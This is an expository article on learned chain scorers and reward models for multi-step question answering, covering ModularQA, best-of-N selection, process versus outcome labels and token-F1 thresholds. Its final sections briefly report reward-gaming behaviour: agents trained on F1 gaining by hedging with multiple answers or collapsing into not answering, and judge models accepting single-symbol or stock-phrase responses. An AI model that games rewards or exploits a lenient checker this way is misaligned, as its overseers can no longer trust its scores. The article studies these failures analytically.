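# Learned verifiers for multi-step reasoning chains: what a chain scorer can and cannot catch

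## Reasoning chains, final answers and the job of a scorer

A chain scorer is a classifier that takes a question and the intermediate steps of an attempted answer, and estimates the chance that the attempt ends in the correct answer. A question-answering system uses one to choose which answer to return when it has made several attempts at a multi-step question. *Text Modular Networks* (Khot, Khashabi and colleagues, 2020) describes a system called ModularQA that answers one such question, "How many percent of the national population does not live in Bangkok?", using a paragraph that gives the share of people who do live there. ModularQA first generates the question of what percentage lives in Bangkok, and a reading model finds 12.6 in the paragraph. It then sends not(12.6) to a calculator, which subtracts the number from 100 and returns 87.4.

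Decomposition means breaking a complex question into simpler sub-questions in this way. A reasoning chain is the resulting sequence of sub-questions and answers, which here ends in 87.4. The lines of working in a school maths problem are also a reasoning chain, with each line as a step. The generator is the model that produces chains. A verifier is any model or program that judges a chain or an answer, and a chain scorer is a verifier that gives the whole chain one number.

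In best-of-N selection, a generator samples N chains for a question, a scorer rates each one, and the system returns the final answer of the highest-rated chain. ModularQA uses its scorer in a search over partly finished chains, but it chooses among complete chains on the same principle.

### Why a system samples many chains and then chooses

A language model writes a chain from left to right and has no built-in way to go back and correct an early mistake. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) gives this as the reason a single mistake so often ruins a solution. Sampling a second chain gives the model a fresh start. If each attempt at a question succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts is right is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) calls coverage. A model that is right one time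 in five reaches 89% coverage with ten attempts.

Coverage is of no use until something picks out the right attempt. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, measured how much depends on the picking. He had a small model, with one billion parameters, attempt 512 problems from GSM8K 32 times each. GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 grade-school maths word problems that Cobbe and colleagues released. Hou then applied different rules for choosing one attempt out of the 32:

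| Rule for choosing | Problems answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No choice (a single attempt) | 20.9% |
| A check of the answer's format only | 21.3% |
| A checker that is wrong 30% of the time | 28.7% |
| Majority vote among the final answers | 45.5% |
| A checker that is wrong 10% of the time | 53.1% |
| A perfect checker | 77.2% |

The bottom figure, 77.2%, is the coverage, and no rule for choosing among these samples can do better. It falls well short of the 99.9% that the formula would give if every problem had the same 20.9% chance, because problems differ in difficulty and this model almost never solves some of them. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) makes the general point that a stronger verifier can bring a system closer to the ceiling, but only new candidates can raise it.

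Simple counting explains how a checker that is right nine times in ten can still produce a drop as steep as the one from 77.2% to 53.1%. Suppose that only one of the 32 attempts at a hard problem is right. The checker will wrongly accept about three of the other 31, so even if it accepts the right attempt, it cannot distinguish it from those three. Hou made his faulty checkers by randomly flipping the verdicts of an exact one. There is no reason to expect a trained scorer's errors to be random, and if it tends to accept a particular kind of wrong chain, a larger sample will contain more chains of that kind.

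During training, a program can compare final answers with a reference, but a system in use has no reference. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) lists the few domains that do supply a check of some kind, such as code with a test suite or a proof with a proof assistant. In other domains, the system has to choose among the candidate answers. Majority voting needs no scorer, but it fails whenever the most common answer is wrong. A scorer can in principle select a correct answer that only one chain reached. On the DROP questions that ModularQA could handle, Khot and colleagues raised F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, from 80.5 to 87.9 by adding a scorer to a search that had ranked chains by their wording alone.

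### Two datasets: HotpotQA and DROP

In *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) collected 112,779 questions designed to make a system combine facts from two Wikipedia articles. They showed crowd workers a paragraph from each article and asked for a question that needed both. Most of the questions are bridge questions. For example, to say when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born, a reader must first identify him as Thom Yorke and then look up his date of birth. Comparison questions ask about two things of the same kind, such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams.

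The workers also marked the sentences that support each answer, which Yang and colleagues call supporting facts. In one of the two standard test settings, a system receives the two relevant paragraphs shuffled among eight irrelevant ones. But Yang and colleagues set aside 18,089 training examples as mostly answerable from a single paragraph, and a correct answer to a single-paragraph question is not evidence that a system combined information from two.

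*DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tests numerical reasoning over single paragraphs. It contains 96,567 questions about Wikipedia passages, with an emphasis on American football reports and history. The questions require operations such as subtraction, counting, sorting and comparison. One passage reports that a painting sold for $16.3 million against a high estimate of $12 million, and the question asks for the difference. BiDAF, a reading model of the time, found the right sentence but answered $16.3 million without doing the subtraction. Dua and colleagues ran BiDAF while crowd workers wrote the questions, and accepted only those it got wrong.

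About two thirds of DROP's answers are numbers. A program can compare them easily, but they can match by coincidence, since two different pairs of numbers in a paragraph can have the same difference. ModularQA's reading model and calculator could handle only about 14,400 of DROP's training questions, or 18.7%.

### A correct answer and a valid chain

A chain is valid if every step is correct and it answers the question asked. Validity is separate from reaching the correct final answer, and Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured the two separately on GSM8K in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Their final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Their trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose working contains at least one wrong step.

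In one study, one model learned only from whether its final answers were right, after seeing five worked examples, and another learned to imitate solutions that people had written. With majority voting, they got almost the same share of final answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%, but their trace errors were 19.8% and 11.4%. Anyone who looked only at final answers would have had no reason to suspect this gap. Its size is uncertain, because the raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake and the plausible ranges for the two trace errors overlap widely.

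The two properties combine in four ways. The Bangkok and Killgrew examples below come from Khot and colleagues. The circle example comes from *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether verifiers detect faulty derivations.

| Final answer | Chain | Example | Final-answer label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Valid | 12.6% live in Bangkok, so 100 − 12.6 = 87.4% do not | Positive |
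| Correct | Invalid | The area of a circle of radius 2, worked out with the circumference formula 2πr, comes to 4π | Positive |
| Wrong | Invalid | The question depends on when Killgrew married Catherine, and the chain asks only when Killgrew married | Negative |
| Marked wrong | Valid | The same circle, worked out with πr², but with the answer typed as "4pi" where the reference has "4π" | Negative |

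A valid chain can be marked wrong only through a fault in the grading, because if every step is correct and the chain answers the question, the final answer must be correct too. Sometimes the checker fails to recognize equivalent notation. Wang and colleagues give the example of a rule-based checker that could not match "4pi" with "4π". Sometimes the fault is in the dataset. Khot and colleagues examined 30 DROP questions that ModularQA had failed and attributed two of the failures to questions that assumed things the paragraph did not state.

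The right-hand column of the table depends only on the left-hand one. A final-answer label records whether the end of the chain matches the reference, regardless of the steps before it. The Bangkok chain and the circumference chain therefore enter the training data as equally good examples.

How often a flawed chain leads to a correct answer varies with the task. Wang and colleagues had experts check model responses to college-level science and engineering problems, and found that 16.98% reached the right result through a flawed derivation. In a hand-checked sample, ModularQA answered 28 questions correctly, and Khot and colleagues judged all but two of those chains (93%) valid. A sample of 28 is too small to establish a reliable rate. ModularQA also has fewer ways to make an unnoticed error, because a calculator does its arithmetic and one of its two modules has to answer each sub-question.

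### Labels for the answer and labels for the steps

The alternative to a final-answer label is a step label, which records whether one step is correct. The Bangkok chain would receive two, one for the figure of 12.6 and one for the subtraction. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) explains that when a solution is wrong, a final-answer label shows only that there is a mistake somewhere, while step labels also show where it is. A chain with seven good steps and a slip in the eighth gets the same negative final-answer label as a chain that was nonsense from the start.

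Final-answer labels are popular because they take almost no work to produce. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions for each of roughly 7,500 training problems and labelled each solution solely by whether it reached the correct final answer. This produced about 750,000 labels without anyone having to read a solution. Labelling is this easy only because somebody had already written the reference answers, and they are short enough for a program to compare. GSM8K, DROP and HotpotQA all meet both conditions.

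Labelling steps requires an annotator who can follow the argument. Uesato and colleagues gave annotators the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. They discarded about a fifth of the data because annotators disagreed too often or the problem was ambiguous, which left labels for 1,560 solutions. Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. HotpotQA's supporting facts cannot replace step labels, because they identify which sentences matter but not whether a given sub-question is sensible.

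In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) still describe human step annotation as hard to scale. They add that the usual automatic substitute, which completes a chain many times to estimate the value of its steps, takes a great deal of computation.

### From ModularQA to outcome reward models

Khot and colleagues included a scorer as a minor component of ModularQA, which appeared online in September 2020 and at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, the following June. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to separate chains that led to the correct answer from chains that did not. In October 2021, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI made the same idea central to their work on maths problems. They sampled 100 solutions to each test problem, returned the one their verifier ranked highest, and reported a gain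 about as large as that from making the model 30 times bigger. The idea has no single origin, since Cobbe and colleagues also cite an earlier method for ranking samples in collaborative storytelling and a maths paper written at the same time as theirs.

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the current terms in 2022. A scorer trained on final-answer labels is an outcome-supervised reward model, now usually called an outcome reward model, and one trained on step labels is a process reward model. The method for producing outcome labels has changed less than the models have. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes how the training data for AceMath-RM, a recent maths reward model, was made. A program compared each response's answer with the reference answer, as in 2021. A second reward model then ranked the responses, and the developers kept those with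 confident scores, which removed some solutions that reached the right answer through faulty working.

The word "reward" reflects a second use for these models. Besides choosing among finished chains, a scorer can supply the signal in reinforcement learning, where a generator learns to produce more of whatever earns a high score. Hou compared the two uses with the same faulty checkers. With 10% of verdicts flipped, selection achieved 57% of the improvement it would have achieved with a perfect checker, while training achieved 91% in one run and 106% in the other. He attributes the difference to the fact that training averages the checker's errors over thousands of attempts, while selection relies on the single attempt with the highest score.

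## How candidate chains are produced and searched

ModularQA builds a pool of candidate chains, adding one sub-question at a time to each chain. It then uses a scorer to select from the pool, and applies that scorer only to complete chains.

### The question-and-answer loop

The documentation published with *ModularQA* shows part of a chain for the question "When did the magazine Wallace Hester work for run?" The generator first produces a sub-question about what magazine Hester worked for, and the reading model returns "Vanity Fair". The system appends this sub-question and its answer to the original question and passes the whole text back to the generator, which produces a sub-question about when the second Vanity Fair ran. The loop continues until the generator produces an end-of-chain marker instead of another sub-question. The last answer before the marker is the chain's final answer.

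Every sub-question has a tag naming the module that should answer it, either the reading model or the calculator. The reading model is a version of RoBERTa trained on SQuAD 2.0, a dataset of questions about single paragraphs. It answers by copying a phrase from the text. The generator therefore has to put each step in a form that one of these two modules can handle. Khot and colleagues trained the generator without human-written decompositions. They generated example chains automatically from DROP and HotpotQA questions, then fine-tuned BART, a pretrained model that turns one text into another, to produce the next sub-question in each chain.

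The generator receives the original question and the answers so far, but not the paragraph. In the Hester example, it adds the word "second", which comes from neither the question nor the first answer. The word may distinguish two magazines of the same name, or it may send the reading model to the wrong one. The generator has no text to check it against, and a single chain depends on several such guesses in a row.

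Newer systems use the same loop with different components. *SEARCH-R* (2026) runs it with large language models on HotpotQA and two similar datasets. Before answering a sub-question, the system determines whether to rewrite it based on the earlier answers, then retrieves text for that sub-question alone.

### How many sub-questions to sample

The simplest way to run the loop is greedy decoding, in which the generator always takes the most probable next word. This produces one chain per question, which leaves a scorer with no alternatives to compare. ModularQA instead samples several candidate sub-questions at each step, so the chains form a tree.

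The search draws N × r^i samples at step i. In their appendix, Khot and colleagues set N = 15 and r = 1/2. If the first step is step 0 and fractions are rounded down, this gives 15 candidates for the first sub-question, 7 for the second, 3 for the third and 1 for the fourth. A tree of three-question chains could then have up to 15 × 7 × 3 = 315 branches. A footnote in the main text gives the starting number as 10 instead, which would allow at most 10 × 5 × 2 = 100 branches. Duplicates and chains that end early make the real pool smaller.

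The schedule puts most of the samples at the start because a bad first sub-question spoils every branch that grows from it, while a bad second sub-question spoils only one branch, and its siblings may still be good. The search still takes a lot of compute, since every new branch needs a call to the generator and another to one of the answering modules. According to the *ModularQA* documentation, inference is slow but easy to spread over many machines.

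### Ranking chains by their wording and by the scorer

ModularQA ranks chains by a score, where lower is better. The score's first component, θ, is the share of words in a chain's sub-questions that do not appear in the original question. This measure assumes that a faithful decomposition mostly reuses the original wording. A sub-question about a person or event that the original never mentioned is probably off topic.

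θ is cheap to compute but crude. One of the paper's footnotes describes a penalty for question words that a chain leaves out, but the formula in the appendix counts only new words. Under that formula, the Killgrew chain in the earlier table loses nothing for leaving out Catherine, even though the omission is what makes it wrong.

The second component, δ, is the scorer's estimated probability that the chain's final answer is wrong, which it learned from final-answer labels. The combined score is

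θ + λδ, with λ = 10.

An invented example, with made-up values of δ, shows how the two components trade off. Suppose a paragraph reports that the Alder bridge is 420 metres long and the Corran bridge 385 metres, and the question is "Which of the two bridges is longer, Alder or Corran?" Let θ be the number of different new words, ignoring numbers and the calculator's notation, divided by ten, the number of words in the question.

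| Chain | Final answer | θ | δ | θ + 10δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks "Which of the two bridges is longer?" and stops | Corran | 0.0 | 0.70 | 7.0 |
| Asks "How long is Alder?" and "How long is Corran?", then compares | Alder | 0.2 | 0.10 | 1.2 |
| Asks "How many metres does Alder measure from end to end?" and the same for Corran, then compares | Alder | 0.8 | 0.05 | 1.3 |

On θ alone, the first chain ranks first because it copies its only sub-question from the original. The reading model could not make the comparison and picked the wrong bridge. Once δ is included, the first chain ranks last by a wide margin. The other two are close, but the third chain's 0.6 penalty for six extra words slightly outweighs its 0.5 advantage on δ. In a ten-word question, one new word counts as much as one percentage point of δ, so θ decides only between chains that the scorer rates almost equally.

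This weighting also exposes the system to the scorer's mistakes. If the scorer had given the first chain a δ of 0.05, that chain's total would have been 0.5 and ModularQA would have answered "Corran".

### Why the search can drop unfinished chains

Best-first search keeps a list of unfinished and finished chains and always works next on the one with the lowest score. If that chain is unfinished, the search samples possible next sub-questions, gets their answers and adds the longer chains to the list. If the chain is finished, the search can stop and return its answer, provided that no unfinished chain could reach a lower score.

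That condition holds because a chain's score, where lower is better, never falls as the chain grows. An unfinished chain is scored only by θ, which cannot fall because further sub-questions can add new words but cannot remove any. (This requires a fixed divisor, such as the length of the original question. If the divisor were the chain's own word count, θ could fall when a later sub-question used only old words.) When the chain ends, the search adds 10δ, which cannot be negative because δ is a probability. The search can therefore discard an unfinished chain that already scores worse than a finished one without losing the best chain in the tree.

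Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020) used the same property to speed up text generation in *Best-First Beam Search*. Beam search, the usual method, extends a fixed number of partial sentences in parallel. They made it up to ten times faster by extending the most promising partial sentence first and dropping those that could no longer score highest.

Pruning probably saves less work in ModularQA, because the two components of its score differ in scale. In the bridge example, the best finished chain scores 1.2, so the search can discard an unfinished chain only after it has introduced twelve new words. If the scorer gave a finished chain a δ of 0.01, which indicates near certainty, the total would be 0.3 and three new words would be enough. Pruning therefore helps most on questions where a finished chain gets a low δ. On other questions, the shrinking number of samples is mainly what limits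 the work.

### What the search and the scorer each add

Khot and colleagues measured the contribution of each part by removing it. The figures are token F1 scores on the subsets of the two datasets that ModularQA could handle. Token F1 is the harmonic mean of word precision and word recall between the predicted and reference answers.

| Method | DROP | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, one chain | 60.2 | 42.4 |
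| Search ranked by θ alone | 80.5 | 57.5 |
| Search ranked by θ + λδ | 87.9 | 61.8 |

The full system beats greedy decoding by 27.7 points on DROP and 19.4 on HotpotQA. (The paper's text gives the DROP difference as 18 points, which does not match its table.) About three quarters of each gain comes from the search with θ, without the scorer. This search tries several decompositions and ranks them with a word count that needs no training.

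The scorer adds another 7.4 points on DROP and 4.3 on HotpotQA. These gains close 38% of the remaining gap to a perfect score on DROP but only 10% on HotpotQA.

On DROP, how much the scorer helps depends heavily on the type of question. It raised F1 from 58.3 to 81.0 on comparison questions, but only from 95.8 to 96.6 on complement questions, such as what share of people do not live in Bangkok. Complement questions had little room for improvement. There is also essentially one sensible way to decompose them, and a chain that follows the question's wording is likely to use it.

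Comparison questions allow more errors that involve no unusual wording. In the bridge example, a chain could look up both lengths correctly and then return the name of the shorter bridge. Its sub-questions would be the same as those of the correct chain, so θ would be the same too. Because the scorer's input includes the original question, the intermediate answers and the final answer, it can in principle learn that "longer", 420 and 385 do not go with "Corran". This is a plausible explanation for the 22.7-point gain, although the ablation does not test it directly.

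### The limit set by the pool

On HotpotQA, the full system falls 38.2 points short of a perfect score. The ablation cannot show how much of this gap a better scorer could close, because it does not separate questions where the scorer failed to pick a good chain from questions where the search never produced one. Separating them requires an oracle, a selector that uses the reference answer to always pick the best available candidate.

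*Multi-hop Reading Comprehension through Question Decomposition and Rescoring* (2019) reports such a test for DecompRC, an earlier system for HotpotQA. DecompRC splits the question into sub-questions in one way for each of three reasoning types (bridging, intersection and comparison), rather than searching a large tree, and answers them with a reading model. For each decomposition, a scorer built on BERT, another pretrained language model, then uses the answer and its evidence to estimate whether the answer is correct.

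Choosing the decomposition whose answer the reading model was most confident about gave an F1 of 61.73. Predicting the reasoning type from the question alone gave 63.59. The scorer reached 70.57, so judging the decompositions after seeing their answers helped considerably. An oracle that always chose the best candidate reached 76.75. The scorer thus captured about 59% of the possible improvement over the confidence rule, and a perfect scorer would have added 6.2 points more. No scorer could have gained the remaining 23 points, because none of the candidates had better answers.

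One of the paper's examples shows how a pool can lack a good chain. The question asks which animal races for a national title as part of a certain post-season college football game. DecompRC's approach splits it into two sub-questions, the first asking which game that is and the second which animal races there. The paragraphs mention several post-season games, and only the race identifies the right one. Because the first sub-question leaves out the race, even a person who saw only that sub-question would have to guess. A scorer that reads the original question might detect that the result looks wrong, but it could not supply the missing alternative. Khot and colleagues also found such failures in ModularQA, where the search had not sampled the decomposition that the question needed.

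Sampling more chains raises the limit, but by less than the size of the pool suggests. Suppose that one in ten of the generator's first sub-questions is usable, and that a chain with a usable start always succeeds. With 315 independent chains, the chance that all of them fail would be practically zero. But ModularQA's 315 branches grow from only 15 first sub-questions, and the chance that all 15 are unusable is 0.9^15, or about 21%. If there are only 10 first sub-questions, as the footnote has it, the chance is 35%. *When More Sampling Hurts* proves that, in general, correlated attempts are less likely to include a correct answer than independent attempts with the same average success rate. It also notes that attempts with a long shared beginning resemble each other more than attempts that branch early.

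Later systems try to improve the pool of candidate chains. The system in *Reasoning in Trees* (2026) rephrases the whole question and decomposes it again if its first attempt at retrieval does not yield a satisfactory answer, so the first step changes as well as the later ones. *DISC* (NeurIPS 2025) replaces a fixed schedule like ModularQA's halving with one that adapts to the problem, dividing difficult steps into smaller pieces and sampling those more heavily. Compared with fixed ways of dividing a solution, it reduced the share of problems with no correct answer in ten attempts by 5.0% to 10.5%.

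A third approach uses the verifier's criticism to write new candidates. *LLM-as-an-Improver* tested this on 1,055 programming problems, with five candidate programs for each. With Google's Gemma 4 31B as the generator, a selector that could see compilation results and some test cases chose a correct program for 87.58% of the problems. An oracle that always picks a correct program when there is one would have reached 88.91%, so better selection could have added only 1.33 points. All five programs were wrong on the remaining 117 problems, and repairing them or starting again solved 18 of these. But the complete system also returned wrong programs for 18 problems where the original pool contained a correct one, so its overall score equaled the oracle's.

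A larger pool helps less when the verifier accepts some wrong chains. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* analyses a system that picks at random among the candidates its verifier accepts. Suppose the generator is right one time in five, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct chains and 10% of wrong ones. Of every 100 chains, the verifier accepts 18 correct ones and 8 wrong ones, so an accepted chain is correct 69% of the time. With ten samples, the pool contains a correct chain 89% of the time, but the system returns one only 66% of the time. As the number of samples grows, the chance that the pool contains a correct chain approaches 100%, while the chance that the system returns one approaches only 69%. Reducing the verifier's false acceptances from 10% to 5% would raise that limit to 82%.

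## Labelling chains by their final answer, and the F1 threshold

To collect training chains for their scorer, Khot and colleagues ran ModularQA's search on the training questions, guided only by θ, the measure of new words. They started from 5 candidate sub-questions instead of 15 to save time. They labelled each complete chain by comparing its last answer with the reference answer. This is simple when both answers are single numbers, but a reading model returns phrases, and two phrases can partly match.

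### Token F1 and exact match

Exact match, the strictest comparison, counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the reference after normalisation, which usually means lower-casing both and removing punctuation and articles. One of ModularQA's HotpotQA questions asks which British actor, born on 10 July 1977, starred in *12 Years a Slave*. The chain ends in "Chiwetel Umeadi Ejiofor". A human marker would accept this against a reference of "Chiwetel Ejiofor", but exact match rejects it because of the middle name. ModularQA is especially prone to this because the phrases its reading model copies can easily be a word longer or shorter than the reference.

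Token F1 gives partial credit instead. Let p be the number of words in the predicted answer, g the number in the reference, and o the number of words they share. Precision is o/p and recall is o/g, and their harmonic mean simplifies to

F1 = 2o / (p + g).

For the two versions of Ejiofor's name, o = 2, p = 3 and g = 2, so F1 is 4/5, or 0.8. The formula ignores word order, so "January 8, 1706" scores 1 against "8 January 1706", although the two fail exact match. It also gives every word the same weight, so a shared surname counts no more than a shared "of".

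### What a threshold of 0.2 accepts

Khot and colleagues labelled a chain positive if the F1 of its final answer exceeded 0.2. Rearranging 2o/(p + g) > 0.2 gives

p + g < 10o.

One shared word is therefore enough when the two answers total fewer than ten words, and two shared words are enough when they total fewer than twenty. Names, dates and amounts are rarely as long as five words, so for most answers the rule accepts anything that shares a word with the reference.

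Some wrong answers pass this test. Another of ModularQA's chains looks up the dates of the Battle of Aidenbach (8 January 1706) and the Sendling Christmas massacre (25 December 1705). If a question asked only for the date of the battle and a chain returned the date of the massacre, F1 would be 0 because the two dates share no word, and the chain would be a negative example. But if the massacre had taken place a year later, the same mistake would have produced "25 December 1706", which shares the year with the reference. F1 would then be 2/6 = 0.33, and the chain would be a positive example. Similarly, "Smokey Robinson" scores 2/4 = 0.5 against "Tony Robinson", the writer of a sitcom in another HotpotQA question.

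Comparison questions can give wrong answers a positive label, because the most likely wrong answer is the other option, and two options of the same kind can share words. In the invented question about the Alder and Corran bridges, the wrong option scores 0 if the options are "Alder" and "Corran". If they are "Alder bridge" and "Corran bridge", the wrong one scores 0.5 and a chain gets a positive label whichever bridge it picks, so the labels don't show which chains are correct.

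When the reference and predicted answers are both a single word, such as "yes", a bare number or a one-word name, F1 can only be 0 or 1, so every threshold between those values gives the same label. A longer prediction can score in between. If the reference is "sixteen" and the reading model copies "has written sixteen children's books", F1 is 2/6 = 0.33.

### How the labels treat numbers

Ordinary token F1 treats a number like any other word. If the reference is "56 yards", the answer "54 yards" matches one of two words and scores 0.5, even though the number, the only part that matters, is wrong. To prevent this in their evaluation of DROP, Dua and colleagues set F1 to zero when the numbers in the answer and the reference do not match.

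Neither the *ModularQA* paper nor its documentation specifies which version of F1 produced the scorer's labels. The documentation gives separate evaluation scripts for DROP and HotpotQA, but these measure the finished system. The choice of F1 probably affected few of the DROP labels, because ModularQA answers difference and complement questions on DROP with only a number from the calculator, leaving no other words to overlap. HotpotQA has more answers in which a number is part of a phrase, such as a full date.

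Khot and colleagues treated text and numbers differently earlier, when they generated example decompositions to train the generator. They kept a sub-question for the reading model if its answer overlapped with the expected one, but kept a calculator step only if its result equalled the expected one. For the scorer's labels, they describe a single F1 rule.

### What a higher threshold would change

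Raising the threshold to 0.5 makes the condition p + g < 4o, so one shared word is enough only if the two answers have at most three words in total. An F1 of 1 requires both answers to contain exactly the same words. The table shows the effect on a few cases. The June 1943 and Trojans cases come from *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, in which Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared F1 scores with a language model's verdicts on 1,176 answers.

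| Reference | Chain's answer | Correct? | F1 | Label if F1 > 0.2 | Label if F1 > 0.5 | Label if F1 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January 1706 | January 8, 1706 | Yes | 1.00 | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Chiwetel Ejiofor | Chiwetel Umeadi Ejiofor | Yes | 0.80 | Positive | Positive | Negative |
| 2 June 1943 | June 3, 1943 | No | 0.67 | Positive | Positive | Negative |
| Tony Robinson | Smokey Robinson | No | 0.50 | Positive | Negative | Negative |
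| 8 January 1706 | 25 December 1706 | No | 0.33 | Positive | Negative | Negative |
| sixteen | has written sixteen children's books | Yes | 0.33 | Positive | Negative | Negative |
| the Trojan side | Trojans | Yes | 0.00 | Negative | Negative | Negative |

A threshold of 0.5 rejects the Smokey Robinson answer and the wrong date in 1706, but it also rejects the correct answer about the sixteen books. No threshold can separate the wrong date from the sixteen-books answer, because they have the same score. Requiring an F1 of 1 removes every wrong answer in the table, but it also rejects a correct answer that differs only by Ejiofor's middle name. No threshold accepts the Trojans answer, because "Trojans" and "Trojan" count as different words.

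The effect of the F1 threshold depends on how many answers overlap with the reference without matching it exactly. Khot and colleagues report that their finished system scored 48.5% on exact match and 61.8 on F1 on HotpotQA, so partial matches contributed 13.3 points. Each partial match can add at most one full answer's credit, so at least 13.3% of the answers were partial matches. If they typically scored about 0.5, the share was nearer 27%. On DROP, the two measures were 86.6% and 87.9, and the same assumption gives a share of less than 3%. The threshold could therefore have changed many labels on HotpotQA and few on DROP. This is only a rough guide, because these figures describe answers selected by the full system, whereas the labels covered a pool of chains that no scorer had filtered.

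The paper gives no reason for choosing 0.2 and reports no test of another threshold. A low value does protect good decompositions from being marked down because the reading model copied a few words too many, which may have been the motive. (Researchers who estimate step labels by sampling face a similar choice of cut-off.)

The error analysis in the same paper uses a higher threshold, counting an answer as an error if its F1 is under 0.5. An answer between 0.2 and 0.5 is therefore a success in the scorer's training data but an error in the analysis. If the scorer ranked a chain ending in "25 December 1706" first, the analysis would record an error even though the scorer had followed its training labels. "Smokey Robinson", with an F1 of exactly 0.5, would count as a success under both thresholds.

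### Errors of other answer checkers

Token F1 with a low threshold is unusual among rule-based checkers, because most of them err by rejecting correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in the automatic checks that supply rewards for reinforcement learning. In the maths studies, nearly everything that rule-based checkers accept is correct (a precision of at least 0.99), but they accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, the figure falls to between 35% and 58%. One audit of 226,000 rejected responses found that 38.5% were correct and had most often been rejected because of their language, formatting or notation.

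Small decisions in the checking software can greatly change which answers it accepts. Gupta and Joshi report an audit in which four configurations of widely used maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of reference answers that had been rewritten in mathematically equivalent forms. One checker also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger.

Wan and colleagues give examples of the same sensitivity in token F1. They report a score of 0 for "56,000" against "56000", and for "2,732" against "2732". A normaliser that deleted the comma would have raised both scores to 1, so these failures come from one implementation and not from the F1 formula. Normalisation of this kind would not fix the scores of 0 for "Second" against "2" and for "Boycott" against "their nations boycotted games". F1 also gave full marks to a wrong answer. The symbols for the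 even integers and for the integers modulo 2 contain the same characters in a different arrangement, and the answer used the wrong one.

As Gupta and Joshi argue, whether a checker tends to wrongly accept or wrongly reject answers depends more on what it tests than on whether it is a rule or a model. For example, a rule that requires an exact match rejects correct paraphrases, while a rule that requires only one shared word accepts the name of a different person called Robinson.

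A language model can instead judge whether two answers mean the same thing. These judges recognise paraphrases, but they often accept responses they should reject. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one study in the survey found that a model-based verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong responses and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong responses and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. Another study submitted responses consisting only of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. Llama-3-70B accepted them 80.6% of the time on average, and OpenAI's o1 accepted 6.0%. Both models date from 2024, and the study did not find that larger judges were reliably safer.

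Judging short factual answers seems to be much easier. Wan and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as their standard and found strong agreement when they checked 100 of its verdicts by hand. A cheaper model, Flash-Lite, gave the same verdict on 97.62% of the 1,176 answers. When they inspected the 28 disagreements, they found that Flash-Lite was wrong in 15 and Flash in 13. Agreement between two related models can hide mistakes that both make, and the survey cites a finding that nine leading judges made such similar errors that they were worth only about two independent votes. But comparing "Smokey Robinson" with "Tony Robinson" is far easier than checking a mathematical derivation. For labelling a fixed set of chains with short answers, a judge model now looks like a better choice than any F1 threshold, though Khot and colleagues had no cheap judge of this quality in 2020.

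### Token F1 as a training reward

Researchers have since also used token F1 to train search agents, which are language models that send queries to a search engine, read the results and then answer, much as ModularQA alternates between questions and answers. In reinforcement learning, the reward is often the F1 of the agent's final answer, without any threshold.

This creates an incentive to hedge. Suppose an agent has narrowed a question down to two one-word answers and assigns each a probability of 0.5. Giving one of them yields an expected F1 of 0.5, while giving both guarantees an F1 of 2/(2 + 1) = 0.67. Giving both yields a higher expected F1 whenever the agent assigns its more likely answer a probability below two-thirds. Under exact match, giving both always scores 0.

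Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, compared the two rewards using Search-R1, an established recipe for training search agents that normally uses exact match. They trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, and tested them on seven datasets. The averages for the larger model were:

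| Training reward | Exact match on the test questions | Token F1 on the test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 42.2% | 49.6 |
| Token F1 | 39.1% | 47.1 |
| Token F1 with penalties | 42.9% | 52.5 |

Training on F1 gave worse results than training on exact match, even when the results were measured by F1. Early in training, the F1 model's answers were about 18% longer on average. Hedging would make answers longer, but Xu and colleagues do not check whether the extra words were alternative guesses.

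The main damage came from a collapse in which the agent stopped answering. Its overall score dropped sharply, while its accuracy on the questions it did answer stayed fairly stable. Xu and colleagues explain that a missing answer scores zero, the same as a wrong one, so the agent loses nothing by not answering. They changed the reward to subtract 0.1 if the agent did not search and another 0.1 if it did not answer. This stopped the collapse and lifted the F1-trained model slightly above the one trained on exact match. The ranking was the same for the smaller model, which had exact match scores of 28.8% when trained with plain F1, 29.7% with exact match and 32.1% with F1 plus penalties.

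The explanation is incomplete, because exact match also gives zero to both missing and wrong answers, and the exact-match run did not collapse. If anything, F1 should make omitting an answer less attractive, since a wrong answer often gets some credit for a shared word. The repaired reward also differs from the exact-match reward in both its partial credit and its penalties, so its narrow lead cannot be attributed to partial credit alone.

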